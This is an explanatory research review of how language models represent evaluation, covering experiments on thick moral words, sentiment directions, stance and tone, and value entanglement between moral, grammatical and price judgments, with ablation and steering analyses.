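Willemsen and Reuter used six negative and six positive thick words, applied either to what Amy did or to her character, and analysed the answers of 779 people.

| What the speaker takes back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Something the word entails (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| Evaluation in a negative word, behavior | 7.29 |
| Evaluation in a negative word, character | 7.21 |
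| Evaluation in a positive word, character | 6.22 |
| Evaluation in a positive word, behavior | 5.98 |
| A suggestion that holds in most contexts ("some" for "not all") | 3.04 |
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | 2.70 |

Taking back the evaluation in "cruel" sounded about as contradictory (8.05) as denying that a couch is furniture (8.07). "Honest" had the lowest rating of the thick words (5.12 for behavior), but this was still well above the average for either kind of suggestion.

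The test should in principle separate thick words from value-associated ones. Calling an afternoon sunny and adding that you aren't saying anything positive about it would be a little strange, but hardly contradictory. Willemsen and Reuter didn't include value-associated words, so their experiment can't confirm this.

### Why praise is easier to withdraw than blame

The difference between positive and negative words in these ratings is called the *polarity effect*. Willemsen and Reuter (2020) had reported it a year earlier in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*. In the larger study, every negative word was harder to cancel than its positive counterpart. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found the effect in other sentence forms and for thin words such as "good" and "bad". The result for thin words is surprising because calling an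 act good seems only to say something positive about it.

One possible explanation is that people can easily imagine misplaced honesty but not justified cruelty. If that were the full explanation, the effect should shrink when the word describes someone's character, since honesty is nearly always a good trait even if some honest answers are not good. Willemsen and Reuter found no significant change. Another possible explanation is that negative words can damage a person's reputation, so listeners may be less willing to let a speaker take them back.

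*Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) offers a third explanation. We expect people to be minimally decent, and we often use "friendly" or "honest" to say that someone has met this standard, without praising them. Negative words have no such weaker use, because we don't expect people to be minimally cruel.

The first experiment, with 700 participants, used speakers who insisted that they meant the word neutrally. The average rating for positive thick words was 4.90, almost exactly the middle of the scale, but few people answered near there, and the most common answers were 1 and 9. This suggests that some participants heard the word as praise and others as plain description. The social explanation instead predicts a general shift towards lower ratings.

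In a second experiment, 340 people rated how far an act described by a single word departed from what they expected of others. Acts described by negative words departed by 1.66 points on average, and those described by positive words by 0.91. The same people approved of the positive acts, such as honesty, about as strongly as they disapproved of the negative ones, even though the positive acts were closer to what they expected.

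A third experiment varied the act. Andrew's colleague Eric greets him in the hallway. In one version Andrew just says "Good morning" back, and in the other he smiles and wishes Eric luck with a presentation. Another colleague then calls what Andrew did "friendly". The 505 participants, some of whom read a similar story about "compassionate", took the word to express much less praise when the act merely met expectations, and the odds of choosing the exact neutral point were 4.6 times higher. Willemsen and colleagues acknowledge that the result could instead be explained by wishing someone luck being kinder than returning a greeting.

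Positive and negative evaluative words aren't symmetric. Calling someone cruel almost always condemns them, but calling someone honest may do little more than describe them. A direction built by subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore probably gets more of its evaluation from the negative words, and its neutral point may not lie halfway between the two averages.

### Thick words matched for valence

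*Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), published in *Cognitive Science*, provides the most direct evidence that evaluation differs from pleasantness. It compares thick words with non-thick descriptive words of similar valence in English, Dutch and Italian, using the cancellability test, a Cloze task (in which people fill in a missing word) and networks of free associations (the words that come to mind in response to a given word). The two kinds of word produced different effects even when carefully matched, so valence alone can't explain what is special about thick words.

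This may seem to conflict with an earlier paper from the same line of research, *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022). It found that a thick word's valence reliably predicts how it behaves in the cancellability and Cloze tasks, and so do the words it tends to occur with. The paper's explanation is that people learn automatic positive and negative associations from words they often meet together. A simple formula shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that the contradiction rating $C$ for a word depends on the strength of its valence, $|v|$, and on whether it is thick ($T = 1$) or not ($T = 0$):

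$$C = a + b\,|v| + c\,T$$

The 2022 finding implies that $b$ isn't zero, because thick words with different valences get different ratings. The 2026 finding implies that $c$ isn't zero either, because thick and non-thick words differ even at the same valence. Valence can help explain why "cruel" is harder to cancel than "cowardly" without explaining why thick words differ from non-thick words.

In a 2024 talk announced on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Matteo Colombo and Giovanni Cassani drew the same conclusion from English, Dutch and Italian data. The talk appears to be part of the same project, so it adds little independent support.

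The 2026 study found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words, which seems to conflict with the polarity effect. The range of words and languages tested may explain this. Willemsen and colleagues had tested only moral words and only native English speakers, and said they didn't know whether the effect would hold more widely. It is still reasonable to expect the effect from English moral words, because it has appeared repeatedly with those words and speakers.

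Moral, epistemic and aesthetic thick words also did not reliably differ from one another. "Courageous", "smart" and "tasty" seem to belong to a single class, at least on these measures.

### Valence matching and non-moral evaluation

Researchers who study language models can match words on valence too, and the SentiWords pairs show one way to do it. Take the usual difference between a good word and a bad one, and subtract the difference between two value-associated words with the same scores:

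$$\big[h(\text{honest}) - h(\text{rude})\big] - \big[h(\text{sunny}) - h(\text{moldy})\big]$$

The words in each bracket differ by 1.47 points in sentiment, so valence cancels if the model represents it roughly as SentiWords scores it. The difference between people and things should also largely cancel, since "honest" and "rude" both describe people, and "sunny" and "moldy" both describe things. Approval and disapproval remain because only the first bracket contains them. Some of the words' specific meanings, such as truthfulness, weather and mold, also remain, and researchers would need many such sets of words to average them out.

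However, dictionary scores may not match what a model has learned. Hauser and Schwarz (2023), in *Semantic Prosody*, point out that words with no positive or negative tone of their own can influence people's judgments if they mostly occur alongside positive or negative words. "Cause", for instance, sounds neutral, but people mostly write about causing damage, trouble or pain. A language model learns from such patterns, so it may give different valences to two words with equal scores. Matching the words' usual neighbours as well as their scores would reduce this problem.

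Even perfect matching on valence would not make the direction a moral one. "Delicious", "boring" and "stupid" are also thick words, which people use to evaluate meals, lectures and ideas. If moral and non-moral thick words behave as alike in a model as they do in the 2026 study, a direction that separates thick words from equally pleasant or unpleasant descriptive ones will respond to evaluation of any kind. The eval scores are another reason for caution, because non-moral thick words scored higher than moral ones on average, and "disgusting" scored seven times as high as "cruel". To call such a direction moral, a researcher also needs to compare moral thick words with non-moral ones of the same valence. If the direction is moral, a cruel remark should score differently from a boring lecture, although both descriptions express disapproval.

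## What has sentiment research found about a single good-bad direction?

Language models contain a direction along which positive texts score high and negative texts score low, and removing it can make the models much worse at telling the two apart. Someone searching carelessly for a moral direction could easily find this one instead. Sentiment researchers have worked out what their direction fails to capture, and some of their checks can be used on moral directions.

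### Five ways to find the direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) made one-line film reviews by filling the gaps in "I thought this movie was …, I … it" with two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". They then used five methods to derive a direction from the hidden states at the adjective.

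The first three methods were the difference of means, a logistic-regression probe and principal component analysis. The fourth, k-means, sorts the hidden states into two clusters without using labels and uses the line between their centres as the direction. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts a direction until changing the hidden states along it has the largest possible effect on the model's answer.

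In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions found by the five methods had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means identical), while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. The difference of means and the probe gave almost the same direction. The choice of method therefore matters little here. This agreement doesn't show that the direction represents sentiment, because all five methods used the same adjectives.

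The team therefore picked out the tokens with the most extreme scores in ordinary web text. GPT-4's classification of these tokens as positive or negative matched the direction 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method.

To test whether the model uses the direction, they took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and replaced one text's score along the direction with the other's:

$$h' = h + (\hat d \cdot h_{\text{other}} - \hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d$$

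This is *directional patching*, which leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The table gives the share of cases in which it reversed the answer of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, at each method's best layer. The real reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
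| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The directions clearly affect the answer on both templates and real reviews. But the direction found by difference of means, the usual method in moral research, reversed more than four-fifths of the answers on templates and fewer than one-fifth on real reviews. A moral direction tested only on short, uniform sentences may likewise have much less influence on ordinary text.

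### Sentiment at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues also traced where the model stores sentiment in a text. They gave Pythia-2.8B stories in which John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both are invited to a gala, and had it predict whether John feels excited or nervous. The parts of the model that carry information between tokens read mainly from the comma after "John hates parties" and less from the words themselves. These parts moved the information to the second mention of John's name and to the word "feels", where later parts of the model read it.

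Tigges and colleagues call this *summarization*. Replacing the values the model had stored at the commas with those from a story with the opposite preferences reduced its lead for the correct answer by 37%, and doing the same at the words before the commas reduced it by 38%. In a version with full stops and 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, the full stops mattered slightly more than the phrases they ended.

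The final test used real reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced it to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions barely changed accuracy.

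Removing the direction at commas did nearly half as much damage to accuracy as removing it everywhere. It did only about a quarter as much damage to the model's lead for the correct answer, which fell by 18% when the direction was removed at commas and by 71% when it was removed everywhere.

For moral sentences, this suggests reading the hidden state at the end of a clause or at the person's name as well as at words like "cruel", where a direction may mostly measure vocabulary.

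### Removing valence from newer models

Removing a single direction harms sentiment classification much more in some models than in others. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, built a valence direction from about 450 short texts, each written to evoke one of eight emotions or no emotion. He averaged the hidden states for each of these nine groups and took the line along which the averages varied most. Removing this direction at every layer and token reduced accuracy on a two-class version of the Treebank from 88.0% to 82.5% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 50.5%, no better than guessing. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

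But random directions are an easy comparison. If little of the hidden state lies along a random direction, removing it changes little, whatever the direction means. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, made the comparison fairer by scaling the removal:

$$h' = h - \beta\, Q Q^{\top} h, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

The columns of $Q$ span the space of eight emotion directions. For each text, the team chose $\beta$ so that removing this space changed the hidden states about as much as removing a random space of the same dimension.

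In two small Qwen2.5 models, removing emotion lowered accuracy on tweets by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing the random space did. On film reviews, it lowered accuracy by only 0.66 and 0.57 points more, and neither of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These results don't refute Radwan's, because Khan and colleagues intervened at only one layer and left some of the emotion in place whenever $\beta$ was below 1. Using only one layer may matter a good deal. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) replaced hidden states to change which emotion a model identified, and this worked well only when they did it across several consecutive layers. Anyone who removes a moral direction should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, and should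 not take a weak effect at one layer as proof that the model doesn't use the direction.

### The same event in different tones

Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only what several more specific directions had in common. Later work on emotion supports the second possibility. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They extracted 171 emotion vectors, whose main axes were valence and arousal (how calm or intense an emotion is), according to the summary in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026). Fear and sadness, for example, are both unpleasant, but fear is more intense.

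In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (October 2026) asked how much of the difference between positive and negative texts a single direction captures. Such texts usually differ in topic and style too, so the team kept the event the same in both versions. In one example, a restaurant changes its reservation times. In the positive version it tells its guests clearly, and in the negative version a confusing message makes them wait.

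GPT-4o wrote both versions in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). With 221 events, this gave 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts. For each event $s$ and each tone or audience $u$, the team computed the difference

$$\Delta_{s,u} = h(x^{+}_{s,u}) - h(x^{-}_{s,u})$$

in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction and tested it on 33 others.

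When they averaged the differences for the new events over all tones or all audiences, the result pointed almost exactly along the shared direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. In individual pairs, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. If it accounts for a share $p$, the part that remains has length

$$\frac{\lVert R \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

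so even a share of 30% leaves about 84% of the length. The reported medians were between 0.833 and 0.909.

The two results are compatible because averaging cancels what is specific to each pair. Two averages can therefore point the same way even if that direction describes individual texts poorly. This matters for monitoring because a monitor has to score one text at a time.

Some of what remained in the differences depended on tone and audience. A simple classifier using what remained could identify the tone of new events 11 to 36 percentage points more accurately than a strict baseline from shuffled labels. For audience, the margin was 5 to 33 points. Removing a three-dimensional tone or audience space left 46% to 64% of this information by the team's measures, while removing random spaces of the same size left nearly all of it.

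Du and colleagues also removed the shared sentiment direction from their tone directions and steered Llama with the result. GPT-4o judged the steered text closer to the intended tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons with other versions, and 150 of the 152 steered texts kept their positive or negative outcome. Tone and polarity are therefore at least partly separable in this model.

Tone does not account for everything outside the shared direction, though. The two restaurant stories also report different facts (a clear message and a confusing one), which must contribute to the difference between their hidden states. Polarity in this study also mostly reflects how well things turn out, rather than anyone's attitude. A moral version of the study would have to change whether the act was right while keeping the outcome equally pleasant or unpleasant.

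### Tone, target and holder

*Stance* is the position a text takes towards a particular thing. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which has a negative tone but supports the policy. In film reviews, tone and stance usually match, because people who like a film mostly write about it in pleasant words. We therefore can't tell from the film-review experiments whether the sentiment direction represents the tone of the text or the reviewer's opinion of the film.

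Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B label tweets for sentiment, emotional valence and stance in separate prompts. The sentiment labels agreed much better with the valence labels than with the stance labels. Burnham estimates that using the sentiment labels to measure stance would be right at most about two-thirds of the time, even before counting the models' other mistakes.

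Asking a model directly for a text's stance doesn't fully stop it from confusing stance with sentiment. In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "support" too often when a text was positive and "against" too often when it was negative. Telling the models that sentiment was a misleading cue had mixed results for GPT-3.5 and made LLaMA's bias slightly worse on all three data sets. Newer models may do better.

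A moral verdict is more like a stance than a sentiment because, like a stance, it has a target. "The amputation was gruesome, and the surgeon was right to do it" is an unpleasant sentence that approves of the surgeon. A direction that gives it a low score is probably tracking tone. The target also matters when a text contains more than one act. "The thief's trial was a disgrace" condemns the court, whatever it implies about the theft, so a single score for the whole sentence doesn't show who did wrong.

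Sentiment researchers also distinguish the *holder* of an attitude from the author of the text. "The mob thought that sheltering the family was wicked" reports the mob's condemnation, which the author may well not share. If a direction scores this sentence as low as "Betraying the family was wicked", it may be detecting condemnation regardless of who holds it.

Models may already keep some information about different speakers separate. Hybrid Horizons' *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's emotion study, reports that Claude has distinct representations for the present speaker and the other speaker in a conversation. This is a reason to check whose attitude a moral direction follows, although the finding may not apply to people mentioned in a story.

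### Feelings, conduct and things

Neither stance nor sentiment specifies what kind of evaluation a text makes. *Appraisal theory*, which the linguists James Martin and Peter White set out in 2005, distinguishes three kinds. *Affect* expresses a feeling ("scared", "grateful"), *judgment* evaluates people's behavior or character ("unfair", "brave"), and *appreciation* evaluates things and performances ("beautiful", "boring").

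Affect, judgment and appreciation are hard to tell apart in practice. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks. One student labelled "it's been a weird 100 years" as appreciation, because it evaluates the years, and another labelled it as judgment. When the speaker in another talk mentioned people who hadn't liked the music, one student labelled this as affect, although the instructions were to label only the speaker's own feelings.

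The team compared the students' labels with each other and with an experienced researcher's labels, which were also the standard for evaluating three language models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Comparison | Affect | Judgment | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
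| Students with the researcher | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen with the researcher | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama with the researcher | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral with the researcher | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

All of these figures are low. Judgment, the category closest to morality, has the lowest agreement in every row except Mistral's. The models correctly labelled 84% to 90% of the affect sentences but only 16% to 22% of the judgment sentences, many of which they mislabelled as affect.

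The task is probably easier than the study's results suggest, because none of the students was a native English speaker, they didn't discuss their disagreements, and they had to label whole sentences that often contained several evaluations. Judgment also isn't always the hardest category. Imamovic and colleagues cite an earlier study of book reviews in which two annotators agreed slightly better on judgment than on affect.

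Even so, researchers who use a language model to label sentences for a moral direction should check for this error, because it would class condemnations of conduct as expressions of feeling. The framework also suggests comparing "The guests were terrified", "The soup was revolting" and "The cook lied about the meat". All three are negative, so a sentiment direction would score them all low, but only the last reports a wrong. However, the framework's category of judgment is broader than morality, because it includes praise for qualities such as resilience.

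### Negation, edited texts and templates

*Valence shifters* are words that reverse, strengthen or weaken the tone of other words, such as "not", "very" and "hardly". They can be used to test whether a direction follows the meaning of a phrase or only its individual words. Tigges and colleagues used 27 negated phrases, such as "Don't doubt it". In GPT-2 small, the word "doubt" had a negative score in the first layer and a positive one by the tenth. The score reversed in this way in 89% of the examples with the difference-of-means direction and in all of them with the probe. The model had therefore combined the word with its negation, and the direction reflected the combined meaning.

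Negation is just as useful for testing moral sentences, but its effect is less regular. "Not good" usually means bad, whereas "He didn't steal the bicycle" means only that he didn't commit this wrong, not that he did anything especially good. "She didn't pull the child out of the pool" can describe a serious wrong even though its only negative word is "didn't". A direction based on vocabulary would score "didn't steal" nearly as low as "stole". Phrases such as "with her permission" and "by accident" are also worth testing, because they can change the verdict on an act with little effect on the tone.

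*Counterfactual edits* change one property of a text and leave the rest alone. Li and colleagues used two kinds, both generated by GPT-3.5, to train a small network that corrects a model's stance judgments. One kind changed a text's words and sentiment but kept its stance, and the other changed the text just enough to reverse its stance.

Both kinds of edit can also test a verdict direction. It should score a theft about the same after a cheerful retelling, but differently after an edit reveals that the owner had agreed. A direction that measures tone would fail the first test, and one that measures the topic of theft would fail the second.

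Edits can change more than the researcher intended, so they need to be checked. One person checked 80 pairs of Du and colleagues' texts and found the event and its sentiment intact in all of them. GPT-4o mini also checked 80 pairs and classified the sentiment as changed in four.

Templates give the tightest control because their sentences differ only in the chosen words. They also make it easy to test a direction on new words, as Tigges and colleagues did when they built theirs from adjectives and tested it on verbs. But a moral version of their template, such as "What she did was …", would be completed with words like "cruel" and "kind", so it would again test vocabulary rather than moral verdicts. It is better to vary neutral wording that changes the verdict, as in selling "her own" or "her neighbour's" bicycle.

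Sentiment research also shows why a moral test set needs good, bad and neutral texts. Besides the sentiment direction $y$, Tigges and colleagues found a direction $x$ for emotionally charged words of either sign. The directions for positive and negative sentiment are then

$$p = x + y, \qquad n = x - y$$

In the moral case, $x$ would be moral relevance and $y$ the verdict. A direction built from good and neutral deeds, like La Cava and Tagarelli's, corresponds to $p$, which contains both relevance and verdict. Adding bad deeds makes it possible to separate the two, because $(p-n)/2$ gives the verdict and $(p+n)/2$ gives moral relevance.

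## Do models confuse moral good with other kinds of good?

A direction built from good and bad deeds could also respond to things that are good in other ways, such as a well-formed sentence or an expensive watch. Cho and colleagues tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. Many models rated a sentence's grammar, or the price of something it mentioned, differently depending on the sentence's moral content. The researchers call this *value entanglement*. An earlier version of the work, presented in 2025, compared only moral and grammatical good.

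### Two sets of 68 sentences

The test sentences describe 17 acts, of which seven are good (such as donating a kidney), three neutral (such as taking the elevator) and seven bad (such as attacking a crowded venue). The first set, MoralGrammar68, has four versions of each act, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. Each sentence got about 41 ratings of each kind.

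| Sentence | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | −7.45 | −9.20 |

People had no trouble separating the two. Across all 68 sentences, their moral and grammatical ratings correlated at only 0.05.

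The second set, MoralEconomic68, adds an irrelevant object to each act, again in four versions. For example, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko, a $7,500 Omega or a still more expensive Patek Philippe. Retail prices served as the correct answers, and nobody collected human ratings for these sentences.

### Moral content changes other ratings

More than 30 models rated the same sentences, ten at a time. Their moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more in every chat model except Gemma 2 9B (0.91), and neither bad grammar nor an expensive watch changed those ratings much. The other ratings were often much worse. In the table, the first two columns of figures compare a model's grammar ratings with people's ratings of grammar and of morality. The last two compare its price ratings with the logarithm of the real price and with its own moral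 ratings.

| Model | Grammar: people's grammar | Grammar: people's morality | Price: real price | Price: own morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
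| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

When Qwen2.5 7B rated grammar, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects, even though that sentence has "saving" where it should have "savings".

GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 are now old models, and the large commercial models from 2026 hardly show the effect. But age isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 Nano came out at the same time as GPT-5.4 and still mixes up morality and price. Size doesn't explain it either, since the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the strength of the effect for grammar (0.03) or price (−0.08). Models from the same family tended to behave alike. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer their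 companies' newest models, but their successors are unlikely to do much worse on this task.

The price results are partly due to an unclear prompt. It asked models to rate each sentence's economic value, from near $0 to above $1,000,000, and a model could reasonably interpret this as including the value of the deed. When Cho and colleagues defined economic value as the object's market price, regardless of moral connotations, the correlation remained significant in only 5 of the 19 models that had shown it. In OLMo 3.1 it fell from 0.89 to 0.01. Most of these models could evidently distinguish price from moral worth when the prompt specified price.

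The correlation for grammar is harder to explain this way. When given a definition of grammaticality, 6 of 11 models still showed a significant correlation, and adding a few rated examples made it stronger in 10 of the 11. When asked to reason step by step before rating, none of the 11 models showed a significant correlation for grammar, and only 4 of the 19 did for price, so the confusion mostly affects answers given without that reasoning.

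### Directions from lists of phrases

Researchers can't see the hidden states of closed models, so Cho and colleagues used two embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which convert a text into a single vector. They built the moral direction from the mixed lists of thin and thick phrases, subtracting six phrases of criticism, such as "unethical" and "truly nefarious", from six of praise. They built the grammatical direction by contrasting phrases such as "well written" and "linguistically correct" with phrases such as "poorly written" and "ungrammatical".

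In OpenAI's embedding model, the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.58, but each correlated at only 0.04 with a control direction for physical movement. Two directions therefore don't overlap just because they come from the same model. The overlap between the moral and grammatical directions could come from words of approval and disapproval, since both lists contrast praise with criticism and a list about movement presumably doesn't. The price lists fit this explanation, because "expensive" is neither clearly praise nor clearly criticism, and the team found no overlap between morality and price in the same model (−0.06). Google's model fits less well, because scores along its moral and price directions correlated at 0.62.

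More fundamentally, the grammatical direction doesn't measure grammar. In OpenAI's model, the test sentences' scores along it correlated at 0.14 with people's grammar ratings and at 0.68 with their moral ratings. In Google's model, the figures were −0.09 and 0.59. This is probably because "ungrammatical" and "poorly written" describe bad grammar but are themselves grammatical, so the subtraction had no examples of bad grammar to work with. A moral direction built from adjectives may likewise capture how people talk about morality instead of how the model represents a deed.

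Directions from evaluative adjectives can also be expected to overlap because different scales of meaning partly reflect the same few dimensions. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from ten pairs of opposites each. They used the vectors that Google's Gemma 3 models assign to words before any processing. When they scored 301 words on all 28 scales, three underlying dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation. These dimensions resembled the ones psychologists have found in people's ratings since the 1950s: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

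Overlap matters for steering. If $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ are directions of length one with an angle $\theta$ between them, adding $\alpha$ units of the first changes the score on the second too:

$$\hat v \cdot (h + \alpha \hat u) = \hat v \cdot h + \alpha \cos\theta$$

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the models' answers follow this pattern. For example, they moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" and checked whether the model then associated winter more with "kind". Across the scales, the size of these side effects was proportional to the cosine between the two scales' directions.

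They don't regard the overlap as a defect. When they applied a transformation that removes much of it, the word scores agreed about 20% less well with human ratings. People do think of soft things as kind, so an overlap between two directions doesn't by itself show a mistake. A score that departs from human judgment, as the grammar scores do here, is better evidence.

### Directions inside the models

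For open models, Cho and colleagues could use hidden states and real examples. They derived the grammatical direction from correct and incorrect sentences, the price direction from expensive and cheap objects, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg, and the moral direction from 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones. All five bad deeds printed in the paper involve technology, such as nanobots, an engineered virus or a deepfake, and none of the five good ones do. Still, scores along the moral direction agreed with people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios, so it can't track only technology. In a further check, none of the three directions tracked the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

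The moral and grammatical scores of the test sentences were strongly correlated in many models, with a peak of 0.75 at layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B. At that layer, a sentence's grammatical score depended even more on its moral content than on its errors, while its moral score didn't depend significantly on the errors. Cho and colleagues emphasise this asymmetry, which matches the ratings, but it is less consistent in hidden states. Grammatical errors affected the moral score in the last layer of the same model, and in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B at the layers the team selected for analysis.

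The correlation between moral and price scores changed sign between layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one, where sentences about good deeds scored as cheaper. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed similar reversals. If morality and price shared a single "good" direction throughout the model, the correlation wouldn't change sign.

The team also replaced the brand names used to find the price direction with generic descriptions, so that "Banksy painting" became "famous painting". The correlation with morality remained, so familiar brands don't explain the overlap. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation peaked at 0.95. At that layer, the price direction hardly measures price, because its scores are almost the same as the moral ones.

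A model's hidden-state scores can also appear to mix moral good with other kinds of good when its answers don't. Qwen3 32B's grammar ratings had almost no correlation with people's moral ratings (0.04), yet its scores along the grammatical direction clearly depended on moral content. Later layers may separate the two, or the difference of means may have picked up something the model doesn't use when it judges grammar. Either way, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave good ratings, we can't infer that a moral direction in those models would separate moral good from other kinds.

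Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap starts in pre-training, since the word "good" applies to so many things. The models they examined did show it before any instruction tuning. Tuning made no significant difference in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, but in Mistral Small 24B it changed the correlation between moral and grammatical scores by 1.07 at one layer. A change larger than 1 means the correlation was positive in one version of the model and negative in the other, so later training can change these directions a great deal.

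### Reversing the moral direction

To find out whether the moral direction affects the other ratings, the team changed it while the model was answering. Their formula adds a strength $\alpha$ to ordinary ablation:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d$$

The text's new score along the direction is then

$$\hat d \cdot h' = (1-\alpha)\,(\hat d \cdot h)$$

Ordinary ablation ($\alpha = 1$) gave unreliable results even in the basic check, where ablating the moral direction should make moral ratings worse. The team therefore used $\alpha = 2$, which they call *double ablation*, on every token, at one layer at a time. This reverses the score, so a good deed scores as low as it previously scored high.

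In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, double ablation of the moral direction lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. The model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's too, though the effect varied by layer. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B behaved similarly. Ratings of animal size, temperature and wetness showed no consistent change.

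Reversing the grammatical direction made grammar ratings worse, as expected. Reversing the price direction had no consistent effect on price ratings. Cho and colleagues think this is because the price ratings were already so poor that they could hardly get worse.

The paper describes the improvement as the result of removing moral information, but double ablation doesn't remove it. A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a grammar rating $R$ depends on real grammatical quality $G$ and on moral goodness $M$, and that $M$ leaks in with strength $a$ through the direction at the chosen layer and with strength $c$ through everything else:

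$$R = G + (a + c)\,M$$

After ablation this becomes

$$R' = G + \big[(1-\alpha)\,a + c\big]\,M$$

If the direction carried the whole leak ($c = 0$), then $\alpha = 1$ would remove the leak from the rating completely. Setting $\alpha = 2$ would reverse the leak, so that good deeds got lower grammar ratings, and agreement with people would be no better than without ablation. Double ablation helps when $c$ is also a substantial part of the leak, because the reversed part then cancels it. The experiment therefore suggests that much of the moral information reaches the answer by other routes. The moral ratings also suggest this. If the direction were their only source of moral information, reversing it should have reversed them, but they still agreed with people's ratings at 0.68.

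### Morality or pleasantness?

The good deeds in these experiments are also pleasant to read about and the bad deeds horrible, so pleasantness could have caused the leak. In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff (2023) had earlier looked for moral value and selfish, pleasure-based value in GPT-3.5 embeddings and found the two "deeply entangled". For example, winning the lottery got a high moral value and losing one's wallet got a low one.

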